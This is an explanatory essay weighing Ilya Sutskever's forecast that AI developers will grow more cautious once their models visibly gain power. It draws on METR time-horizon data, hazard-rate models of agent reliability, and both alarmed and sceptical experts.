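# Whether AI developers underrate their systems and grow more alarmed as those systems visibly improve

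## The prediction and what it claims

In November 2025 the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever predicted that AI developers, the people at companies that build the most capable AI models, will become far more cautious once their systems begin to feel powerful to them. He argued that the systems did not feel powerful yet because they made too many mistakes. He also expected the public and governments to want action as AI became visibly more powerful. If he is right, advances in AI will themselves bring about some of the caution that AI safety requires. Two competing views are that developers already overrate their systems and that the systems' growing power will not alarm people in time.

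Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. In June of that year he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he now leads. The journalist Akshita Singh writes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that SSI has one declared product, a "safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. She puts its total reported funding at $8 billion. Sutskever therefore has a stake in his prediction that rivals will adopt an aim his own company already advertises.

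### What Sutskever said

The prediction comes from *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Sutskever, published on 25 November 2025. About 56 minutes in, Patel asks how SSI plans to make very powerful AI go well. Sutskever says he has changed his mind and now cares more about AI reaching the world "incrementally and in advance". He says that people who discuss the dangers are discussing systems that do not exist, and that "it's very hard to feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can learn to do anything a person can). He compares this to trying to imagine being old and frail, then returning to a reality where you are not. Most people who work on AI cannot imagine future AI either, he says, because it differs too much from what they see from day to day.

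He says that to the people working on it, "the AI doesn't feel powerful because of its mistakes", but that at some point it will. He then predicts "a big change in the way all AI companies approach safety", saying that seeing the AI become more powerful will make them "much more paranoid". He also expects fierce competitors to collaborate on safety, and sees a "first small step" toward this between OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI grows "more visibly powerful", he expects governments and the public to want "to do something".

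Any of these claims could hold without the others. Developers might fail to feel the power of AI today, then race harder once they do. Companies might become more cautious without voters becoming alarmed, or the reverse.

The claim about perception also gives two reasons why developers might underrate AI. Current systems look weak because they make mistakes, and future systems are hard to imagine because they are unfamiliar. If mistakes are the main reason, alarm should rise as models stop failing at ordinary work. If the main reason is the difficulty of imagining future systems, one striking demonstration could raise alarm even while the model still fails at simple tasks.

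Early in the interview, Sutskever gives an example of the mistakes. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever finds this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests. He suspects that companies choose training tasks with those tests in mind and that the models apply little of what they learn to other work. He likens them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and mastered every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100.

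Sutskever gives no date for his forecast. Asked when an AI that learns as well as a person might exist, he answers 5 to 20 years, and he thinks current methods will "go some distance and then peter out". The models of 2026 may therefore not be the ones he expects to feel powerful, and developers staying calm that year would not have refuted him. He also does not define "paranoid". He comes closest when he later says that companies' strategies will converge, that they will find some way to talk to each other, and that they will all want their first truly superintelligent system to care for people or for sentient life. He would also like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but he does not know how to impose one and does not predict that companies will.

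Sutskever concludes that developers should show AI to people step by step. He says "You've got to be showing the thing" and calls reading an essay about what AI will do "incomparable" to watching an AI do it. This conflicts with SSI's default plan, a "straight shot" to superintelligence with no products sold on the way, which would spare the company the compromises of the market. Sutskever concedes the tension and says that his change of mind may alter the plan. Patel also argues for gradual release, on the grounds that engineers made aircraft and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and correcting the failures. His argument doesn't require anyone to become alarmed, whereas Sutskever's depends on people reacting to what they see. But in the first minute of the interview, Sutskever remarks about the huge sums going into AI that "we get used to things pretty fast".

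### The version of 2023

Sutskever tells Patel that he predicted collaboration between competitors in a talk about three years earlier. The best match is his TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. According to Lanka Business Online's *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the talk was recorded on 17 October 2023. That is closer to two years before the interview, so he either misjudged the interval or had another talk in mind.

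In that talk, Sutskever described a force that gave him hope. A year earlier, he said, only enthusiasts thought computers might become more intelligent than people, but the idea spread after many people talked to a computer that understood them. He predicted that as models improved, everyone would see "how much trepidation is appropriate", and people would begin to act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". Competing companies would share technical information to make their AI safe, and governments might do the same. As examples, he cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which leading AI companies had begun to work together, and OpenAI's published promise to help a rival that was far ahead and close to AGI instead of competing with it. He said the people who run and staff AI projects would feel each generation of progress too, and that this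 would "change collective behavior".

In both 2023 and 2025, the prediction is that people will act differently when they see more capable AI. The 2023 version mentions chatbots' errors only as "strange gaps" that researchers would eventually close. The 2025 version adds the claim that errors hide AI's power from the people who build it, and also introduces the word "paranoid".

The two versions also make it hard to set a baseline for scoring the forecast. In 2023 Sutskever said that collaboration was already happening. Two years and several generations of models later, he could point only to a first small step. By his own account, then, a large rise in capability had led to little cooperation, and a fair test has to count only what companies did together beyond the level of November 2025.

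### What would count for and against

Forecasts are the clearest test of whether developers fail to feel the power of AI. If Sutskever is right that they do, their predictions should fall short of what models later achieve, and they should raise those predictions as models make fewer mistakes. Predictions that exceed what models achieve would count against him. But he speaks of feeling, not belief, and a researcher may sincerely expect AGI within a few years and still run a project as though nothing unusual were coming. Developers' conduct is better evidence of that gap than opinion surveys, which can miss it.

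The claim about companies concerns alarm, meaning a belief that AI is dangerous enough to need action now. Statements are weak evidence of alarm because a company loses little by making them. Actions that lose it money, time or market position are stronger evidence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* reported at the time of ChatGPT's fourth anniversary in late 2026, OpenAI calls for safety standards that rival developers would share. OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". The call for standards commits OpenAI to little, but the pause, if it set the company back as much as OpenAI says, is the kind of conduct that Sutskever's forecast requires.

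Any test of Sutskever's prediction has to consider why companies change as well as whether they do, because he expects them to change when they see AI's power. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or frightening event short of catastrophe, could produce the same caution in developers who had never thought their systems especially capable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several prominent hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026, so caution in that year has at least two possible causes. The best evidence for the prediction would be a company that slowed down after a jump in capability, before anything had gone wrong and without a law that forced it to. Evidence against it would include a company that loosened its safeguards as it watched its models improve, or caution that stayed confined to one or two firms, since Sutskever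 said "all AI companies".

He makes a weaker prediction about governments and the public, that they will want to act. Polls would support it if demand for action rose after people had used or watched stronger models, especially if those who saw the most worried the most. Worry about jobs or fraud would fit less well, because he attributes the whole problem to power. He also doesn't say what governments will want to do. A government that has seen how powerful AI can be may mainly want to have it first, which would defeat the hope behind his prediction even though the prediction came true.

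### Capability, reliability and the time horizon

Talk of powerful systems that make mistakes conflates two properties, capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how often it succeeds on repeated tasks of the same kind. A model that proves a hard theorem on one attempt in ten is capable but unreliable, and someone who relies on it every day mostly sees it fail.

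The best-known measure relevant to both is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) introduced it in March. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and one of the strongest at the time, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The figure for the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

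The calculation fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Then β equals 1, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. A system can look formidable at one success rate and modest at another. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because an accurate figure would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it.

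METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it well. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Much of a model's unreliability therefore depends on the task, and users often cannot tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

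### How far models moved after the prediction

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the week of the interview, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". That is at least a threefold rise in about half a year, but the measurements are rough. METR corrected an error in its calculations between the two measurements, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks, Understanding AI explained that the evaluators saw too few failures to determine the model's limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

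METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a changed set of tasks, so they do not extend the earlier series exactly. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse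 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A different measure is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks to track its models. METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's wider conclusion that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

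AI models look far less reliable in ordinary work than on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because employees know their own projects and work faster than METR's contractors, but Naam argues that this explains a factor of ten at most.

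So developers at those companies still saw AI fail one in five tasks of a few minutes, a year after Sutskever said that mistakes kept AI from feeling powerful. Yet The Indian Express describes informal polls and interviews at Anthropic in which employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the number may be far too high. But it reflects how powerful the model felt to the people using it, which suggests that the feeling Sutskever predicted can arrive well before the mistakes are gone.

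## The case that mistakes hide AI's power from its builders

Sutskever only briefly explains why mistakes should mislead the people who know AI best, but his remark supports a longer argument. Developers use their own systems for real work, so they see failures every day. One failure on an easy part of a task can ruin hours of good work, and the developer then sees only the ruined result. Developers therefore underestimate what the system can do at its best. Once errors are rare enough for long tasks to come out right, their estimates quickly catch up.

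Developers meet failures daily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, finish research work without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so researchers have to check the good work as well.

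Researchers do not necessarily see fewer failures when a model improves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Such a change could also hide a model's improvement. If researchers delegate harder work each time a model improves, they will keep seeing about as many failures as before, and a much stronger model will seem no more dependable than the last one.

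A single failure does so much damage because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each must succeed, and the steps fail independently. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes about 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would not notice an improvement from 50% to 90% per step, because both agents would seem useless. The next two tenfold cuts in the error rate would take the agent from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding.

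This arithmetic assumes that every error is fatal. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, compared transcripts of failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and by a later model. It found that models had become much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating an action that had not worked.

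### A half-life for AI agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord turned the same reasoning into a model of METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human working time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the agent has a half-life, which is simply its 50% time horizon *h*. Its probability of finishing a task of length *t* is

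p = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the longest task it can finish at success rate *p* is

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A user who will accept only 99% reliability gets a horizon 1.45% as long as *h*, the 50% horizon. That is 52 seconds when *h* is one hour and about 14 minutes when *h* is 16 hours. The argument from mistakes depends on a lag between the two horizons. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years.

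In the model, success on tasks of a fixed length rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon grows 22-fold. That takes about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or a year and a half if it doubles every four. A developer's opinion might catch up over the same period, though developers with short tasks would see the change long before those with long ones.

Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, although his has one adjustable number instead of two. He offered the constant rate only as an approximation. He noted that human success seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate would imply, perhaps because people are better at correcting a failed step.

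### What Claude Opus 4.5 did to the model

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's formula badly. On METR's original tasks its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, much longer than that of older models, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

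The measurement is rough. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Even the lowest value implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes under Ord's formula, which is longer than METR's 27 minutes, but that figure is also an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Where the success curve is that flat, a few extra failures on short tasks can change an 80% horizon a lot.

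Opus 4.5 was nevertheless an extreme case of a general pattern. In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate would make them about three times shorter. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of survival times that lets the hazard rate rise or fall. The rate is constant when the curve's shape parameter, κ, is 1, and falls as a task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, and found no sign that larger models had a lower κ.

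His analysis changed Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 and put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6. With a falling hazard, agents do better than his first model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The difference is enormous at high reliability:

| Success rate the user demands | 1-hour horizon, constant hazard | 16-hour horizon, constant hazard | 16-hour horizon, κ = 0.6 |
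|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizons in the bottom row. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well in the middle of the data. But Ord notes that the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

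A falling hazard supports the claim that felt power lags, because users see many more failures on short tasks than they would expect from the headline horizon. But it weakens the claim that felt power then rises quickly. With κ at 0.6, taking a fixed kind of task from 10% to 90% success requires more than seven doublings of the horizon, compared with four and a half under a constant hazard. That would take over four years at a seven-month doubling time, or two and a half years at a four-month one, so developers would have far longer to get used to each improvement.

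Later measurements suggest that the gap in Opus 4.5 was partly specific to that model or to METR's tasks. The METR chart that Naam reproduces gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, Ord's original formula predicts an 80% horizon of just over five hours. Between the two models, the 80% horizon rose about ninefold while the 50% horizon rose at least threefold, although METR had changed its tasks in between. Reliability on the benchmark was therefore catching up fast in 2026. Developers saw less of this improvement in their own work. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could do at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from the benchmark predicted.

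### Random slips and missing abilities

The argument from mistakes is strongest if errors are random slips by a system that could have done the job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve cannot establish whether they are. A model with an even chance on every one-hour task would succeed 50% of the time, and so would a model that always solves half of those tasks and never solves the rest. Their results differ only when each attempts every task twice, because the first model would succeed both times on 25% of tasks and the second on 50%.

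METR's repeated runs fit the second model better than they fit independent slips. Zhao cites an earlier finding that when a model attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. He also cites an estimate that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. A technical fault shared across runs would also make their results agree, so some of the consistency may come from how METR ran the tests.

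The same data cast doubt on Ord's revised view. Five frontier models in METR's original release show no fall in the hazard rate within a task, under assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote.

When an agent reliably does some jobs and reliably fails at others, developers can learn through daily use which jobs it can do, and they may come to think of it as very powerful at those. Random failures would instead make it look untrustworthy at everything. Consistent failure also makes rerunning a failed task less useful, since the next attempt will probably fail too.

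OpenAI's researchers have found many uses for their agents. To keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median researcher would trade 30% of the team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Yet these agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and some of the same researchers complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop".

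Compounding errors matter less here because a person checks the result and discards the failures. Two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times, so a failed run did not stop their other work. This is good evidence against the idea that frequent errors keep developers from valuing their systems. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's view, because developers can consider a tool worth 40% of their team without being frightened by it.

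### People who changed their minds

If seeing an AI system can make people feel its power, some of them should be able to say when that happened. Three well-known scientists did so in 2023, though only one of them worked at a company building frontier models.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, left Google that May. Ingram recounts in *Should we be afraid of AI?* that Hinton wanted to talk freely about his concerns and had come to believe that models such as ChatGPT were developing human-like intelligence faster than he had expected. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He was impressed, among other things, that Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny. He had also begun to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do, because GPT-4 knew far more than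 any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain.

GPT-4 often invented facts, but this did not reassure Hinton, who told MIT Technology Review that people also misremember and make things up. He compared the systems to aliens whom nobody had noticed "because they speak very good English". On this view, people miss AI's power because the systems seem familiar, whereas Sutskever's explanation was that they often fail. Hinton also gave up his job, which is stronger evidence of alarm than a statement, but he was 75 and cited his age as another reason for leaving.

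Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Hinton. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years. He changed his estimate because chatbots could converse well enough to pass for human. In March 2023 he had signed the open letter that asked developers to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. He then turned his research towards safety, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI.

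Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, fits the argument from mistakes most closely, though he worked at no AI company. In The Economist in June 2022, he called GPT-3 clueless. He and a colleague had asked it nonsense questions. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time, it answered with a date. A year later, after GPT-4 came out, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had assumed that machines were so far from rivaling human intelligence that he didn't need to worry. He spoke and wrote about his fear, including in an Atlantic essay against passing off AI's prose as one's own, but he did not campaign as Bengio did.

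These accounts support the idea that a demonstration can alarm people whom years of argument had not. Bengio and Hofstadter had both known the case for worrying about AI long before it moved them. But the models of 2023 made mistakes constantly, so people could become alarmed before errors became rare. The cases better fit Sutskever's other reason for complacency, that people find future AI hard to imagine until they see a demonstration.

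These accounts are weak evidence of how often researchers become alarmed as AI improves. Journalists seek out a famous scientist who has become afraid, not the thousands of researchers who tried GPT-4 in the same months without becoming alarmed. The scientists may also remember a gradual change of opinion as a single moment. The unmoved researchers who do get heard are prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He knew the same kind of systems and dismissed warnings of existential danger as "complete B.S.", according to Ingram. He first wanted to see a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Seeing the systems alarmed Hinton and Bengio, while LeCun took the systems' weaknesses as proof that the danger was remote.

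Some developers already felt AI's power when Sutskever said that it did not feel powerful to them. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said in a speech in October 2025 that the industry was "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". He pointed to rising scores on coding tests and on tests of whether a model can detect that it is being tested. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought the speech reflected the attitude of many people inside AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Whatever Clark's motives, the reasons he gave were what the systems could do and how little anyone understood them, and neither reason depended on the systems making few mistakes.

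### Whether the mistakes hide anything

Sutskever's own explanation of AI's mistakes fits poorly with the idea that they hide its power. He tells Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are far worse at applying what they have learned to new situations, and calls this a fundamental problem. If companies also train models with tests in mind, as he suspects, high scores exaggerate what the models can do. The mistakes show a real lack of ability, and a developer who finds today's AI unimpressive has judged it correctly.

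His position is consistent if developers underrate future AI, which he calls hard to imagine, rather than the AI they have now. Errors then matter because they make today's AI a misleading guide to a system that would not make them. This claim is more modest than the argument from mistakes, and the arithmetic of multiplied errors does not support it, since that arithmetic concerns power a system already has.

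Sutskever expects current methods to "peter out" and thinks nobody yet knows how to build what comes next, which also affects when developers would become alarmed. If a future method lets AI generalise reliably, it could remove the mistakes and make AI more powerful at the same time. Developers would then not go through a long period in which a powerful system looked weak, and they would have little time between feeling its power and having to deal with it. If no such method arrives for many years, developers could go on selling flawed systems without the change in attitude he predicts. He says companies might earn "stupendous revenue" even if their progress stalls.

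The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both accounts. Models that fail the same task on every attempt lack something the task requires, and METR found them weak at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, attributes the progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is harder to do for a task like choosing a research direction. That agrees with Sutskever's account of why tests overstate the models' abilities. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. Even if a change in the tasks explains part of that gain, developers who used the failures in March to predict what AI could soon do for them would probably have guessed too low.

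## The case that developers overrate their systems

Critics who think developers overrate AI point to the same failures and argue that a system that fails unpredictably lacks an important ability. They also distrust developers' judgment because developers profit from talk of powerful AI, see AI mostly in tests and demonstrations, and in many cases joined the industry because they already expected powerful AI. If the critics are right, growing alarm inside AI companies may be weak evidence of how powerful AI has become.

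### Errors as evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version of this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society, but people stay in control of them and the largest effects take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use those methods, and adopting those products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a higher test score shows progress only at the first.

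In slides for a talk, Narayanan describes a "capability-reliability gap" and uses the bar exam to show why test scores mislead. AI can pass the exam, but the exam measures only part of a lawyer's job, and a model that passes may still invent a legal case when it drafts a brief. In February 2026, he and Kapoor proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability had lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

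The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion from the errors. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that such systems suit low-stakes tasks where rough results are enough, and that making them larger would not make them trustworthy. Later progress has undercut the title's claim. By November 2026 OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that claimed to solve 377 open questions in mathematics, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Marcus's complaint about trustworthiness has held up better. The Mint columnist writes that his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

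New mathematical results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's position much less. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their views, since they expect slow effects even if capability rises fast. They also acknowledged that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", although his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. Their main charge is therefore that developers overrate the effects of a capable model, which could be true even if they judge the model itself correctly or underrate it.

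One of their claims about capability now looks doubtful. In the same piece, they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A year later, agents were doing research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against the claim but does not mean that AI can improve itself without people. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their work, argues that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. It rests on two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents did all the engineering for unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

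The errors AI systems make are also much better evidence against their usefulness than against their danger. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* describes a July 2026 Financial Times column in which John Burn-Murdoch made this point. An AI system that replaces a worker must succeed nearly every time across a wide range of tasks, but one that helps someone hack computers may need to succeed only about half the time. An attacker with such a tool can try ten targets and expect to break into five, and the five failures may do the attacker almost no harm.

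Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2026, they note that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to strengthen its defences. This argument is independent of the claim about slow adoption, so a developer could be wrong about how soon AI will transform the economy and still be right to fear what it can do to a hospital's computers.

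### Who gains from alarm

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera, argues that AI companies and some researchers gain from frightening people. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his October 2024 letter in the newsletter The Batch, lists several incentives. Companies that train large models can push governments to impose rules that burden their competitors, including those that give their models away. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, since a technology able to destroy the world would seem to be worth a lot. Warnings also bring cheap publicity, let a company present itself as the safe alternative, and create customers for firms that help others comply with new rules.

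Ng also describes how a sincere person might become too alarmed. Someone makes a mild warning, receives attention and praise, and makes a stronger one, then keeps going to stay consistent with earlier statements. Ng has not softened his position since. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview, reported in late August, in which he accused a "handful" of large companies of exaggerating AI's risks to win regulation that protects them. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist.

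These suspicions grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. National Review, quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, conceded that the executives might know of troubling developments they had not revealed, but remained "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", since Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched their companies as "virtual utilities". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that regulation would entrench established companies because they can afford compliance costs that new ones cannot, and that strict rules might also hold back the open-source models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

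Even if all of this is true, it does not show that developers overrate their systems, because a company that exaggerates on purpose knows its product is weaker than it claims. Only Ng's account of praise and consistency explains mistaken belief, and he bases it on what he has seen happen rather than on a study.

The companies' lobbying only partly fits the theory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This makes OpenAI's warnings look less sincere. But a company that wanted heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals should have welcomed the audits, unless it expected to get rules it liked better elsewhere. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei for the reverse of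 what Ng alleges. Amodei proposed starting with transparency legislation to address the risk of losing control of AI, and the article argues that this is far too little for the catastrophe he described.

The theory also predicts that companies will warn about danger only when doing so requires no sacrifice. In mid-September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the companies backing Amodei had named a model it would delay. Vance, the US vice president, said their request for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". That criticism was out of date by 30 November, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He also proposed that governments be able to block the training or release of any model, including Anthropic's, that posed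 an unacceptable risk. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) was still critical, noting that the company had just listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A company worth that much can afford a six-week delay and may gain trust from it, but it could have advertised without delaying anything.

Employees who resign give up more relative to what they have. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) replied that alarm had become "a route to celebrity and political influence". Nobody can rule out that motive for one person, but the explanation would fit whatever an employee did, because it treats staying at a company and leaving it as equally good signs of self-interest.

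The Blaze's better objection is the history of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full model over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the model nine months later, and GPT-2 now looks primitive. OpenAI gave something up by withholding it, so the worry was probably sincere, but it was still exaggerated. A sacrifice like this is good evidence that developers are alarmed, but it does little to show that they have judged their system correctly.

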